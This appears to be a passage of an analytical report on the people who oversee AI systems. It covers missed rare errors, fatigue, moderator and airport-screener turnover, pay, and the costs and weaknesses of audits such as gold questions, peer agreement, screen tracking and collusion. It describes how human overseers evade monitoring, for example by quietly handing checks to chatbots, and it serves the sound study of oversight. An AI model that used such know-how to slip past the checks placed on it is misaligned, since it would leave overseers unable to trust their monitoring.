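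*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an older experiment by Dell'Acqua, is the usual source for the idea that better AI makes people careless. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the applicants who were good at mathematics. The applications came from a survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. One group worked without AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and they were told how accurate it was. Recruiters charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn up to $20 more for accuracy.

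Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 85%-accurate AI spent about the same, but those with the 75%-accurate AI spent 10 seconds longer. The group with the worse AI also scored slightly higher on a ten-point scale that combined accuracy with confidence, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. When Dell'Acqua counted only right and wrong decisions, the gap was one percentage point and could easily have been chance. The experiment is decent evidence that people spend less time when the AI is better, but weak evidence that their decisions get worse.

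The recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate followed its advice only about 74% of the time. They got about 74% of decisions right, but would have got about 85% right by copying every recommendation. More of their mistakes came from overruling good advice than from accepting bad advice.

### Clear rules and bonuses

Some checking looks careless only because the instructions are vague. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) asked 307 people to label 100 photographs each by whether a building's entrance was barrier-free for wheelchair users. A third received a one-sentence standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Another third received detailed rules, for example that a doorstep of up to 2 cm is acceptable and that a ramp must have a handrail. The rest received an incomplete version of the rules that left out the handrail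 requirement.

Everyone earned £4.50. Half of the people with each set of instructions could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct. This made six groups.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | About the same as full rules |
| Full rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |
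| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |

Rules improved accuracy much more cheaply than the bonus did. If the employer pays for the extra time at the same rate, full rules cost about 70 pence more per 100 images than the standard and produced about 11 more correct labels, or roughly 6 pence per extra correct label. Someone who is right 80% of the time passes the bonus test about two times in three, so the bonus costs an average of £2 per person. It produced about two more correct labels, which cost more than £1 each before counting the extra time. Writing the rules also costs money, but only once. A smaller bonus might have worked just as well.

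The comparison also favours rules because Laux and colleagues marked everyone's answers against the full rules. People who had only the standard could not have known that a ramp without a handrail counted as a barrier, however hard they tried. They faced a capability limit that the employer could remove by telling them more. The same is true of many annotation jobs, where the client decides what counts as correct and may explain it badly.

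The bonus made a statistically significant difference only for people with the full rules, who reached about 87% accuracy. They were also the only group whose accuracy was noticeably better when they spent longer on an image. Effort seems to help most when people know what they are looking for. So if a company offers its overseers a bonus and they don't improve, it should check its instructions before concluding that they can't do better.

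### Why people miss rare errors

The people in these experiments had plenty to find, since about a third of the statements were false and half of the entrances had barriers. But someone who checks a good AI system may go hours without seeing an error, and errors are easier to miss when they are rare, even for people who are trying to find them.

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe Wolfe and colleagues' classic 2005 demonstration of this effect. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

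Two changes in behaviour seem to explain this. People give up searching sooner, because a quick look seems enough after 80 harmless bags at an airport scanner. They also want stronger evidence before they report a target. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless object generally stays the same.

Experienced professionals miss targets too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

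Attention can also fade the longer people do a monotonous task, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers looks like an example. But the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment were as accurate in the second half of the main task as in the first, and the annotators labelling entrances became more accurate as they worked. Both tasks were short, about an hour for the recruiters and five minutes for the annotators, and both required frequent decisions that could go either way.

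Motivation may also protect attention. According to Kunar and colleagues, laboratory studies have often found that attention declines over time, but recent research suggests that this may not happen when clinicians read real mammograms. Clinicians have a strong reason to care about finding a cancer, unlike most people who rate chatbot answers.

### Whether rewards and breaks help

Psychologists have tried many ways to stop people missing rare targets. In most of their five experiments, Kunar and colleagues asked people with no medical training to search mammograms for cancers. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, offered larger rewards for finding rarer targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, planted extra targets and told people after each one whether they had found it.

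| Remedy | Effect on misses | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Making people respond more slowly | Little or none | Takes more time |
| Telling people, falsely, that they miss more cancers than others | Fewer | More false alarms |
| Giving false feedback on both misses and false alarms | None | More false alarms |
| Having people sign a pledge to do their best | Fewer when searching for letters, no change with mammograms | Works only on some tasks |
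| Stressing the medical importance of the task | Fewer | Needs a task that matters |
| Paying more for rarer targets | Fewer | Rarity still has a stronger effect than pay |
| Planting known targets, with feedback | Fewer | Helps little with other kinds of target |

Money helps people find rare targets, but the evidence is mixed. In experiments by Hadjipanayi and colleagues, people searched for three kinds of target, and the rarest earned the most points towards a £25 lottery. They found rare targets faster and missed fewer of them than people who earned the same for every target, but they still did worse on rare targets than on common ones. One earlier team restored performance completely by raising the reward, while two others reported contradictory results. All of these rewards were small, so a proper wage for catching errors might do more.

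People can also miss less without looking more carefully. In one of Kunar and colleagues' experiments, people looked through 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. Some were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. They missed fewer afterwards but raised more false alarms, because they had become more willing to say "cancer" without getting better at telling the two kinds of image apart.

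An employer may want overseers to be more suspicious, but this can produce many more false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 AI actions are dangerous. More suspicious overseers might catch 85 of them instead of 70, while flagging 3% of the harmless actions instead of 1%. The company would catch 15 more dangerous actions and have to deal with about 2,000 more false alarms.

The results on planted targets are relevant to sentinel tasks, which are errors that companies could plant to reward careful checking. Becker and colleagues had people search for two rare targets, the letters T and O, and varied how often each appeared. People got better mainly at finding whichever letter was planted more often. Eye tracking showed that they inspected no more items than before, but looked first at items that resembled that letter. This supports the earlier worry about planting only a few types of error. A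 company's sentinels need to cover the errors it fears most, including kinds that the AI has not yet made.

Adding a second person is another possible remedy, although reviews differ on whether it worked in Wolfe's later experiments. Kunar and colleagues count it among the methods that helped. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists it among six that didn't, and says that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though they also increased false alarms.

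Breaks are an obvious remedy for fading attention. Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend stepping back before a demanding decision and keeping AI work to set times of day. Their eight-month study of a technology firm with 200 employees is a reasonable basis for this advice, but it doesn't show how many more errors a rested person would catch. Anthropic's figures suggest a limit on how much breaks could help with work like approving commands, because a break that left testers as fresh as they were at the start would only bring them back to catching about 17%.

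If rewards and rest only partly restore performance, the thesis is only partly right about rare errors. The people in Wolfe's experiment knew their only job was to find targets, and they could recognise them, since they found 93% when targets were common. They found only 70% when targets were rare. Suppose a good bonus would have raised that to about 82%. Willingness would then account for half of the loss. The other half would be a capability limit in the sense used here, because no extra pay would remove it, even though everyone knew how to do the job. To reduce it, an employer would have to change the work itself, for example by planting errors or giving people fewer items to check.

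This limit is probably too small to explain what happened with Claude Code. People looking for rare targets in the laboratory still found about 70% of them, while Anthropic's testers, who didn't know they should be looking, caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The comparison is rough because the tasks are very different, but it suggests that a company could gain a lot by giving people a reason to look before it runs into the limits of human attention.

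### Fatigue among workers who supervise AI

Checking carefully is also tiring. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article, reports on a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies. According to Rogelberg, people whose work with AI needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Of those who had experienced "AI brain fry", 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of those who hadn't.

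Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of AI users said yes when asked if they had ever had mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools". The question doesn't separate checking an AI's work from using it a lot. It also requires people to identify the cause of their tiredness, which they may not know. And because the question covers any time in the past, someone who was tired for one afternoon counts the same as someone who was exhausted for months.

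The link between brain fry and wanting to quit could also have other explanations. An overworked employee with a bad manager might both feel exhausted by AI and want to leave. Axios notes that the people most at risk were early adopters who ran several tools or agents at once, and they may have had heavier workloads to begin with. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* says only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion. Brain fry affected 14% of AI users, so even if it caused the whole nine-point difference, it would lead only about one more AI user in 80 to want to leave.

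Self-reports are still useful for studying willingness, because how a job feels partly determines whether people take it and how hard they work at it. If supervising AI feels more draining than other work, employers will have to offer higher pay or better support. Workers whose managers gave them training and help with AI tools reported less brain fry, though those managers may have been better in other ways.

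Surveys are much less useful for measuring how well tired people check. Some respondents said they made more small mistakes when they felt this way, but nobody counted the mistakes, and the people in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were poor judges of their own accuracy. A company that runs AI agents could measure this by recording how many planted errors its overseers catch in each hour of a shift. It would also have to track who actually leaves, because people who say they intend to quit may not do so, especially if they have nowhere better to go.

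## Why overseers leave, and what turnover costs

When an experienced overseer leaves, the employer has to find and train someone else, and less checking gets done in the meantime. A company that attracts 200 careful people can still have too few overseers if half of them leave every year.

Attrition figures often combine people who quit with people who lost their jobs. Someone who quits may have decided that the work isn't worth the pay. A layoff isn't evidence about the worker's willingness, because it usually means that the buyer wants less of the work. The difference matters for content moderation because platforms cut moderators in 2025 and 2026 while expanding automated moderation. If a team of 1,000 shrinks to 700, an outsider can't tell whether 300 people quit or software replaced them.

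TBIJ (2025), a British investigative newsroom, puts the number of moderators worldwide in the tens of thousands, many of them at outsourcing companies. Employers rarely publish how many moderators quit or how long they stay, so the evidence about why moderators might want to leave is better than the evidence about how many do. The closest job with official attrition figures is airport screening.

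### What drives moderators away

Disturbing material is the best-known reason overseers leave. Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000 Kenyan* (2026) mentions a 2024 lawsuit that alleged severe post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety among 140 people who had moderated Meta's content for Sama. The lawsuit can't show how common such harm is, because moderators who felt fine had no reason to go to court. To find out, clinicians would have to assess everyone who started in a given month, including those who soon left, and compare them with workers in an ordinary call centre.

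TaskUs, another moderation contractor, interviewed 34 of its own moderators and concluded that their well-being depends on more than the content they see. As their employer, TaskUs has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible. TBIJ also describes much of what moderators see as mundane, though some of it does lasting harm.

Disturbing material can cause turnover in only some kinds of AI oversight. One of Google's raters ended up moderating violent and sexual material that Gemini had generated, and Sama's annotators had to label intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. But most people who check AI output read things like meeting summaries, invoices and code. Where the material is disturbing, employers can warn applicants, pay them extra, or blur images until the worker chooses to look.

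Quotas and monotony carry over much more fully from moderation to AI oversight. The University of Queensland (2025) describes a study of moderators in India whose targets gave them too little time to consider context, so they left harmful posts up and took innocent ones down. They also relied more on tools that remove flagged words, because this was quicker than judging posts themselves. Google's raters, who have 15 minutes to fact-check two long answers, are under similar time pressure. Checking a good AI system may be even duller than moderation, since moderators regularly find posts that break the rules.

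It is less clear how often quotas make people quit. The Indian moderators had low pay and little training, but they were unlikely to complain because jobs were scarce. Many were new graduates who hoped to enter the technology industry. Where jobs are scarce, an employer may see careless work long before it sees resignations.

Insecure contracts can make people leave or make them stay. An annotator whose project might end tomorrow has good reason to take a steadier job, if there is one. But many of Sama's moderators came from other countries, and their work permits depended on the Meta contract. They could have lost their right to work in Kenya if they quit, so a low quit rate among them would not be evidence that they were content. On platforms such as Mercor, a project can end within days, and the work often runs out before the worker quits.

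The evidence on promotion comes mainly from airport screeners. An American inspector general's report, which i360Gov summarises, attributed their high turnover to low pay and limited career growth. This probably applies to annotators too, since crowd platforms offer few senior jobs. Expert raters can advance in their own professions, but they may stop rating when a better job comes up there. People also give close monitoring as a reason for refusing this kind of work.

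### The cost of replacing people

If a workforce of *N* people has a yearly turnover of *t*, and recruits take *m* months to become competent, then

people in training = *N* × *t* × *m* ÷ 12

A workforce of 1,000 with three months of training has about 125 people in training at any time if annual turnover is 50%, and 250 if it is 100%. The table also shows the cost of an hour of competent checking at a wage of $20 an hour, assuming trainees do no useful checking. Its figures for how many people have more than two years' experience assume that everyone is equally likely to leave at any time.

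| Yearly turnover | In training, out of 1,000 | Cost of a competent hour | More than two years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 63 | $21.33 | 61% |
| 50% | 125 | $22.86 | 37% |
| 100% | 250 | $26.67 | 14% |

If a raise cut turnover from 100% to 50%, the employer could increase the wage from $20 to $23.33 and still pay no more for each competent hour, even before counting savings on advertising and interviews.

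Replacing people costs more when recruits leave early. According to the headline of i360Gov's summary, one in four airport screeners quit within six months. If a quarter of recruits leave just as their three months of training end, an employer that needs 500 competent replacements a year has to train 667. It would then have about 167 people in training at any time, compared with 125 if every recruit stayed.

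Experienced judgement takes longer to replace than basic competence. Suppose people with more than two years' experience catch 80% of errors and everyone else catches 60%. At 50% turnover the workforce catches about 67% of errors, and at 100% it catches about 63%, so about one seventh more errors get through.

The value of experience in AI oversight probably depends on what people have learned. A clerk who has spent three years comparing invoices knows which suppliers use odd formats, and that knowledge stays useful whichever AI writes the summaries. But a rater who knows the typical mistakes of a 2024 chatbot may look for the wrong things in its successor. Companies replace their AI models so often that some knowledge of the models' mistakes would go out of date even if nobody left.

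### Pay and attrition among airport screeners

Airport screeners, like people who check a reliable AI system, spend most of their time looking at things that turn out to be harmless. Before September 2001, private contractors employed US screeners and paid them at or near the minimum wage. Kelley (2026), in *TSA Modernization*, testified that turnover at major airports routinely exceeded 100% a year. Kelley leads AFGE, the screeners' union, which opposes a return to private contractors.

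The federal Transportation Security Administration (TSA) then took over, but it also had trouble keeping people. AFGE cites an inspector general's count showing that TSA hired more than 19,300 officers and lost more than 15,500 in fiscal years 2016 and 2017, so about four in five recruits replaced someone who had left. Officers told the union that local shops and food stores often paid as well or better.

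In July 2023, TSA raised pay by an average of 30%, according to MeriTalk. The largest raises went to officers with 20 years' service. FEDagent's *TSA Employees Get Big Bump in Pay, Agency Asks for Continued Funding* reports that new recruits received only 5% to 10% more but could now reach a higher pay band within five years. The changes addressed the complaints about both pay and careers.

Attrition at TSA roughly halved. In testimony distributed by PublicNow (2024), the agency said attrition had dropped from nearly 20% to roughly 11%. Kelley gives 17.1% for 2022 and 8.6% for 2024. TSA also received more applications. Its *One year later* (2024) reports 328,590 in the first nine months of the 2024 fiscal year, compared with fewer than 300,000 in an average full year.

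The raise may not explain all of the fall in attrition. MeriTalk reports that attrition had already fallen by nearly half before the raise took effect. Officers may have stayed because they expected the money, and David Pekoske, TSA's administrator at the time, said the promise of equal pay had helped. But 2022 was an unusually good year for American workers to change jobs, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. A new collective agreement in May 2024 may have helped later.

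Officers were still dissatisfied with communication and work-life balance, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that TSA had not identified the root causes. If pay did keep officers in the job, it did so partly by making up for problems that the agency hadn't fixed.

TSA says an officer needs four to six months of training. With 45,000 officers and five months of training, cutting attrition from 17.1% to 8.6% reduces the number in training from about 3,200 to 1,600. By the earlier formula, that reduction would pay for a raise of only about 4%. Other benefits, such as fairness, fewer vacancies or better detection, would have to justify the rest of the 30% raise.

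By the same arithmetic, companies have little reason to pay crowd annotators more just to keep them. If an annotator can learn a task in a day, less than 0.3% of the workforce is in training at any time, even at 100% annual turnover. But if safety reviewers need a year to understand a complicated system, half of them would still be learning at 50% turnover.

### What screeners did when pay stopped

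TSA officers had to work through two government shutdowns without pay until later. The first lasted 43 days in October and November 2025. In *Oversight Hearing*, McNeill (2026), the official in charge of TSA, testified that around 1,110 officers left in those two months, at least 25% more than in the same months of 2024. Many cited stress, uncertainty and missed pay. The 2024 figure must have been about 890, so the shutdown may have driven out about 220 extra officers, or one in 200 of TSA's officers.

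The second shutdown, which affected only the Department of Homeland Security, began on 14 February 2026 and lasted 75 days. Absences rose sharply this time. McNeill (2026), in *Funding Lapse and Security Gaps*, reported that by 24 March the share of officers calling out had risen from 4% to 11% nationwide, and to above 40% or even 50% at several airports. The Office of Rep. Van Epps (2026) puts the normal rate at 2%, which would make the increase larger. Waits at some airports exceeded four and a half hours.

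Resignations are harder to interpret. According to Kelley, at least 1,000 more officers had quit by the end of the 75 days, or about 13 a day. That is slightly fewer than the 15 a day who left in the autumn of 2024, when officers were being paid on time. The later figure may exclude retirements and dismissals, so total departures could still have risen. Even so, these figures are weak evidence that unpaid officers quit in unusual numbers.

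Officers had good reason to stay, because quitting meant giving up a federal job over late pay. Missing a shift meant giving up much less. Kelley also said that many officers took second jobs, and that some couldn't afford transport or childcare. An officer who can't afford petrol may still be willing to screen bags. Employers who pay overseers late could therefore lose a lot of checking long before many overseers resign.

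HSToday's *TSA Warns Shutdown Has Pushed Agency to “Damage Control Mode”* (2026) reports that private screeners, who work at a few airports, did not miss a paycheck during the shutdown. McNeill wants more airports to use private screeners for that reason. Kelley replied that the contractors had been paid in advance and might not be next time. Comparing absences at these airports with absences at similar airports with federal screeners would show how much of the increase came from missed pay.

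### Sama, and employers who give up the work

Employers can also decide that oversight work isn't worth doing. Sama started labelling data for Meta in 2017, and by 2019 its Nairobi office had become Meta's moderation centre for all of Africa. Tech-ish's *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Employees After Meta Ends Major Contract* (2026) cites an evaluation that found wages at Sama averaged about 2.5 times the formal minimum wage, with healthcare and a pension. Given that pay and those benefits, finding applicants was probably not the company's main problem.

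In 2019, Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung, a moderator who had organised a strike. He sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, accusing them of unsafe conditions and union-busting. Sama denied wrongdoing. Sama stopped doing moderation work in 2023 after a series of lawsuits, and its chief executive said she regretted taking it on. A case brought by 184 former moderators was still undecided in April 2026, after the court postponed its ruling again in February.

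Sama then concentrated on data annotation. After Swedish newspapers reported that its staff were reviewing intimate footage from Meta's glasses, Meta ended the contract, and on 16 April 2026 Sama gave notice to 1,108 workers. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Sama had tried and failed to save the work. These workers did not quit, so their departure doesn't show whether they would have stayed.

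*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026), published by TIME in November, reported that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. The lawsuits may not fully explain the closure, because Sama had lost Meta, one of its biggest clients, seven months earlier. With Meta's business, it might have been able to keep paying its lawyers.

Still, liability can drive employers away. Suppose a contractor makes a yearly profit of $1,000 on each moderator before any claims, and expects one moderator in 20 to win $30,000 for each year of work. Its expected cost is $1,500 per moderator per year, so it has to charge at least $500 more for each or leave the business. Actual claims can be far larger. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a suit seeking 120 million shillings per person, or nearly $1 million.

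If the buyer agrees to pay the extra $500, the work continues at a price that covers the harm. If it refuses, its budget is what limits the work, even though the contractor looks unwilling. The harm existed before the claims, but moderators bore it themselves.

How much moderators can recover by suing depends on who is liable, because a contractor in liquidation may have little left to pay them. According to Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, the Kenyan litigation tests whether Meta can avoid responsibility because it never formally employed the moderators. If only contractors are liable, the platform can switch to another contractor. According to Tech-ish, Meta's African moderation reportedly moved to Accra through the outsourcing company Teleperformance, so Kenya may have lost an employer while Meta still had moderators.

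A platform that was itself liable couldn't avoid liability by changing contractors. It would have a reason to pay for counselling and limit how long workers spend on the worst material. It would also have a stronger reason to replace those workers with software.

### People who check for free

Unpaid overseers can refuse to do the work. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, ran a bug bounty, which rewarded people who reported security flaws. They closed it in 2026 after being overwhelmed by AI-written reports.

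A report can take a minute to generate and an hour to check. If one report in 20 describes a real flaw, the maintainers spend 20 hours checking reports for each flaw they confirm. If AI then doubles the number of false reports, they spend 39. The bounty made this worse by paying people to send reports without paying anyone to read them. Without the bounty, people have less reason to send guesses, although some may also stop looking for real flaws.

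Willingness seems to have been almost the only limit here. The maintainers could tell real flaws from invented ones, but they were no longer willing to do so at that volume. They could reduce their workload without quitting by changing the rules that produced it, which an annotator on a crowd platform can't do. A small refundable deposit with each report might also have worked, since careless reports would have cost their senders money.

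Volunteer moderators on sites such as Reddit have other reasons to leave. *Online content moderators likely to experience burnout, study suggests* (Hindi, 2023) describes research led by Angela Schöpke-Gonzalez at the University of Michigan. The research traced burnout to conflict between moderators, lack of time and daily exposure to toxic behaviour. Pay might help with the lack of time by letting moderators give up other work, but it would do little about conflict between them.

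### Organising instead of quitting

Workers who dislike their conditions can also organise to try to change them. More than a hundred people joined the first event of Data Workers United, a new international network, held online in late November 2026. Dachwitz (2026), in *Data Workers United*, reports that the research institute DAIR and the Berlin organisation Superrr are behind the network, along with data workers from countries including Kenya, Brazil and the United States. The network plans to offer training and support labour disputes over the next two years, with money from a philanthropic group linked to eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar.

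The founders point to works councils at TikTok and at the outsourcing companies Majorel and Telus in Germany, an association of data labellers in Kenya, and the first strikes by moderators in Spain. Many data workers would find it hard to copy these examples because they work alone and confidentiality clauses often forbid them to discuss their jobs. At the first event, an experienced organiser from Venezuela advised people to start by talking to others and collecting information.

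Organising could improve oversight if it keeps experienced people in their jobs or gives them enough time to check properly. A moderator who can negotiate a lower quota may have less reason to quit and may make fewer mistakes. The experience of airport screeners is encouraging, but their agreement came less than a year after a large raise, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

Federal screeners also have an advantage over data workers, because TSA cannot move an American airport abroad. Meta could reportedly move its moderation from Nairobi to Accra, and a buyer could respond to a successful union by moving its work too. Organisers therefore have good reason to connect workers across borders, so that workers in the next city know what those in the last one asked for.

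## Monitoring and auditing the people who check

Employers who want to reward careful overseers or replace careless ones must tell them apart. This is hard to do from their finished work, because both kinds click "approve" on nearly everything. So employers plant test questions, ask several people to judge the same item, have experts review a sample of the work, and record workers' screens. All of these methods cost money, and some make people less willing to do the job.

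The company in the earlier example has 200 overseers who each make 100 checks a day. A careful overseer catches 72% of errors and a careless one catches 16%.

### Gold questions

Suppose the company adds ten gold questions, each with a planted error, to each person's daily work. A careful overseer will catch about seven and a careless one fewer than two, so a pass mark of five separates them well. Only about 1% of careless overseers pass on any given day.

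About 3% of careful checkers fail on any given day, and about half of them will fail at least once over 20 working days. A company that dismissed people after one bad day would soon lose many of its best staff. It would do better to wait for a month's results, which cover 200 questions and usually measure a person's catch rate to within about six percentage points.

Gold questions test only for errors that somebody thought to plant, and the answers leak easily. If everyone gets the same questions, workers can warn each other in a group chat, and anyone who sees an item for the second time knows it is a test. Fresh questions would prevent this, but an expert has to settle each answer, which costs $15 at ten minutes a question and $90 an hour. Ten new questions a day for each of 200 people would cost $30,000 a day, compared with $20,000 for all the ordinary checking, so companies have a strong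 reason to reuse old ones.

### Several judges and peer agreement

Having three people judge the same item catches individual slips. If the majority decides, three careful overseers catch about 81% of errors, compared with 72% for one. Three careless overseers catch only about 7%, less than the 16% one of them would catch alone, because two of them are rarely paying attention to the same item. The company could instead block an action whenever anyone objects. The careless group would then catch 41%, but with up to three times as many false alarms.

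These figures again depend on the assumption that people's lapses are unrelated. People may also read an item less carefully if they know that two others will look at it.

When nobody knows the right answers, an employer can score people by how often they agree with their peers. This catches someone who clicks at random. But when almost every item is fine, it also rewards approving everything and penalizes someone who finds an error the others missed.

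One correction is to take the rate at which two people's verdicts match on the same item and subtract the rate at which they match on unrelated items. Suppose two raters, working independently, each pick the better of two chatbot answers 80% of the time, and either answer is equally likely to be the better one. They agree on 68% of items, and their verdicts on unrelated items match 50% of the time, so they score 18 points. Two raters who always pick the first answer match 100% of the time in both cases and score zero. But two raters who paste every item into the same chatbot agree on every item and score 50 points, nearly three times as much as the honest pair.

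### Expert re-checks

Suppose experts re-check 5% of items, or 1,000 a day, with five from each overseer. If the AI errs on one task in 100, experts will find an error that a particular overseer missed about once every 71 working days if that overseer is careful, and about once every 24 if careless. Re-checks are therefore a slow way to judge one person. They work much better for judging the whole company, since experts would find about three missed errors a day if every overseer was careful and about eight if none were.

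Re-checks can also find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. They depend on the expert being right and actually examining the item, and experts are less likely to examine it if they can already see the first verdict. Overseers can game re-checks if the sample is predictable. For example, if experts mostly re-check long items, overseers have little reason to read the short ones.

### Time and screen tracking

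The Verge and New York Magazine report that described Katya also describes Chris, a television writer who took jobs through Mercor. Software called Insightful tracked his working time to the second, and Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. If he didn't type for a few minutes, he got a message asking whether he had been working.

According to Insightful, which makes the tracking software, Mercor adopted it after finding fraud among its contractors. Tracking can show that someone billed for an afternoon away from the desk or approved a 500-word answer in two seconds, but it can't show whether a person is thinking about what is on the screen. Careful reading involves little typing, so a tracker that counts keystrokes can record it as idleness.

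Chris began to fear that Mercor would drop him if he was slow. He started switching the tracker off while he read instructions, and when he went over the target time he stopped the clock and kept working unpaid. This also made the company's records wrong. If a task takes eight hours and everyone logs three and a half, the target looks realistic, but each worker earns about 44% of the advertised rate.

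Another contractor, a retail expert, had to write requests that an AI model would fail to answer. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the tracker and asked two chatbots for help, then used a third to check whether the result sounded like AI and to make it sound more human.

An overseer could hand the checking to a chatbot, and the usual monitoring tools might not detect it. A chatbot may be better than a tired person at spotting crude planted errors, so the overseer's score on them could rise. But it may still miss the mistakes that a similar model makes naturally. Scoring overseers on how often they agree with each other rewards those who use the same chatbot, and screen tracking won't detect a chatbot used on a phone. Expert re-checks have the best chance of catching this, but only if the experts do their own reading. If the chatbot's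 verdicts are good enough, the company can buy them directly for far less than a person's wage.

### The price of an audit

A three-minute check at $20 an hour costs $1.00. Adding two more judges, gold questions and expert re-checks roughly quadruples this.

| Part of the audit | Calculation | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| First check | 3 minutes at $20 an hour | $1.00 |
| Two more judges | 2 × $1.00 | $2.00 |
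| Gold questions | 10% more checks for all three judges | $0.30 |
| Expert re-checks | 5% of items, 10 minutes each at $90 an hour | $0.75 |
| Total | | $4.05 |

The total leaves out the cost of writing the gold questions and running the system. The extra judges account for about two thirds of the added cost. An item costs $1.85 with one judge and the same gold questions and re-checks.

In the earlier example, one action in 1,000 was harmful and each harmful action cost the company $5,000. A careless check was worth 80 cents and a careful one $3.60. If the cheaper audit makes careless people careful, the company spends 85 cents to gain $2.80. The full audit is harder to justify, because three careful judges who decide by majority are worth about $4.04, a cent less than they cost.

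For the full audit, the company would also need 660 overseers instead of 200, plus about 33 experts. If the company lacks willing people, having everything judged three times makes the shortage worse.

### Who audits the auditors

The experts may be careless too, so perhaps someone should check them, and someone else should check those people. Suppose each layer re-checks a share *r* of the layer below, at *k* times the cost per item. If the first layer costs $1, the next costs *rk*, the one after that (*rk*)², and so on. When *rk* is below 1, the total for endless layers is

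total cost = first layer × 1/(1 − *rk*)

With *r* = 0.05 and *k* = 15, as in the company's expert re-checks, *rk* is 0.75 and the total is four times the first layer. If *r* rises to 0.07, *rk* is 1.05 and each layer adds more to the total than the one below it, so the total has no limit.

The formula probably exaggerates the problem because it makes each layer 15 times as expensive per item as the last, so the third would cost $225 an item and the fourth $3,375. In practice, experts can check one another at the same $15, which brings the total for endless layers to only about $1.79 per original item. The number of items to check also falls quickly. Of 20,000 items a day, the second layer checks 1,000, the third 50, and the fourth two or three, few enough for a manager to read.

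Collusion is harder to deal with than cost. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers a chain of guardians who have no ethical motives and can make deals with their neighbours. Suppose an auditor would earn $20 for reporting a careless overseer, who would then pay a $100 fine. The overseer can offer the auditor $50 for silence, which leaves both better off. Strulovici concludes that if rewards and punishments are limited, no one monitors the guardians.

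Most people have some ethical motives, and overseers and auditors have to find each other before they can collude. A company can make this difficult by hiding names and assigning re-checks at random. Preventing collusion is harder when everyone works for the same contractor, whose managers may want good audit results as much as the overseers do.

### Secretly testing the monitor

In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) proposes a way to make a monitor do the work when nobody else sees the evidence. Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the night's bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting a match, he can make that report every night without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count.

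Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch on those nights, and only if he reports none on the others. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn him his wage.

Suppose counting costs Bob $1 worth of effort and Ann takes money on 5% of nights. Following Rahman's formula, she could pay $20 for correctly reporting a mismatch and about $1.05 for correctly reporting that there isn't one. If Bob gives the same report every night without counting, he earns $1 a night on average, whichever report he picks. If he counts, he earns $2 on average, or $1 after subtracting his effort. Paying slightly more than this makes counting the better choice. Unlike a simple bonus for catching planted errors, this deal doesn't favor a checker who rejects everything.

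Rare tests need large rewards. If Ann takes money only one night in 1,000, a correct report of a mismatch has to earn $1,000. Rahman acknowledges that the deal also fails if someone who knows about the test tips Bob off. And if the deal is taken literally, Bob would lose his wage for reporting a real theft, since Ann took nothing that night. An employer who used the deal to check AI would also have to pay for reports of real errors, once confirmed.

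Airport security uses a version of this idea. The scanner software sometimes superimposes a picture of a bomb on the image of an ordinary bag, and the screener has to react as if it were real. The TSA also sends testers through checkpoints with hidden weapons. Rahman gives both as examples, along with the known images that Amazon's Mechanical Turk mixes into its tasks. The superimposed picture tests only whether the screener notices it, while a tester with a real weapon also shows whether anyone then searches the bag properly. Anthropic's planted command, like the picture, tested only whether the overseer noticed it. A fuller test would also show whether the overseer reports the command to someone who can act.

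### Who pays the auditor

Auditors can also be inaccurate because the people they audit pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on this problem, run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Many factories there had to have a private auditor measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own.

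The experiment covered 473 factories, about half of which carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team visited a random sample of factories soon afterwards and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

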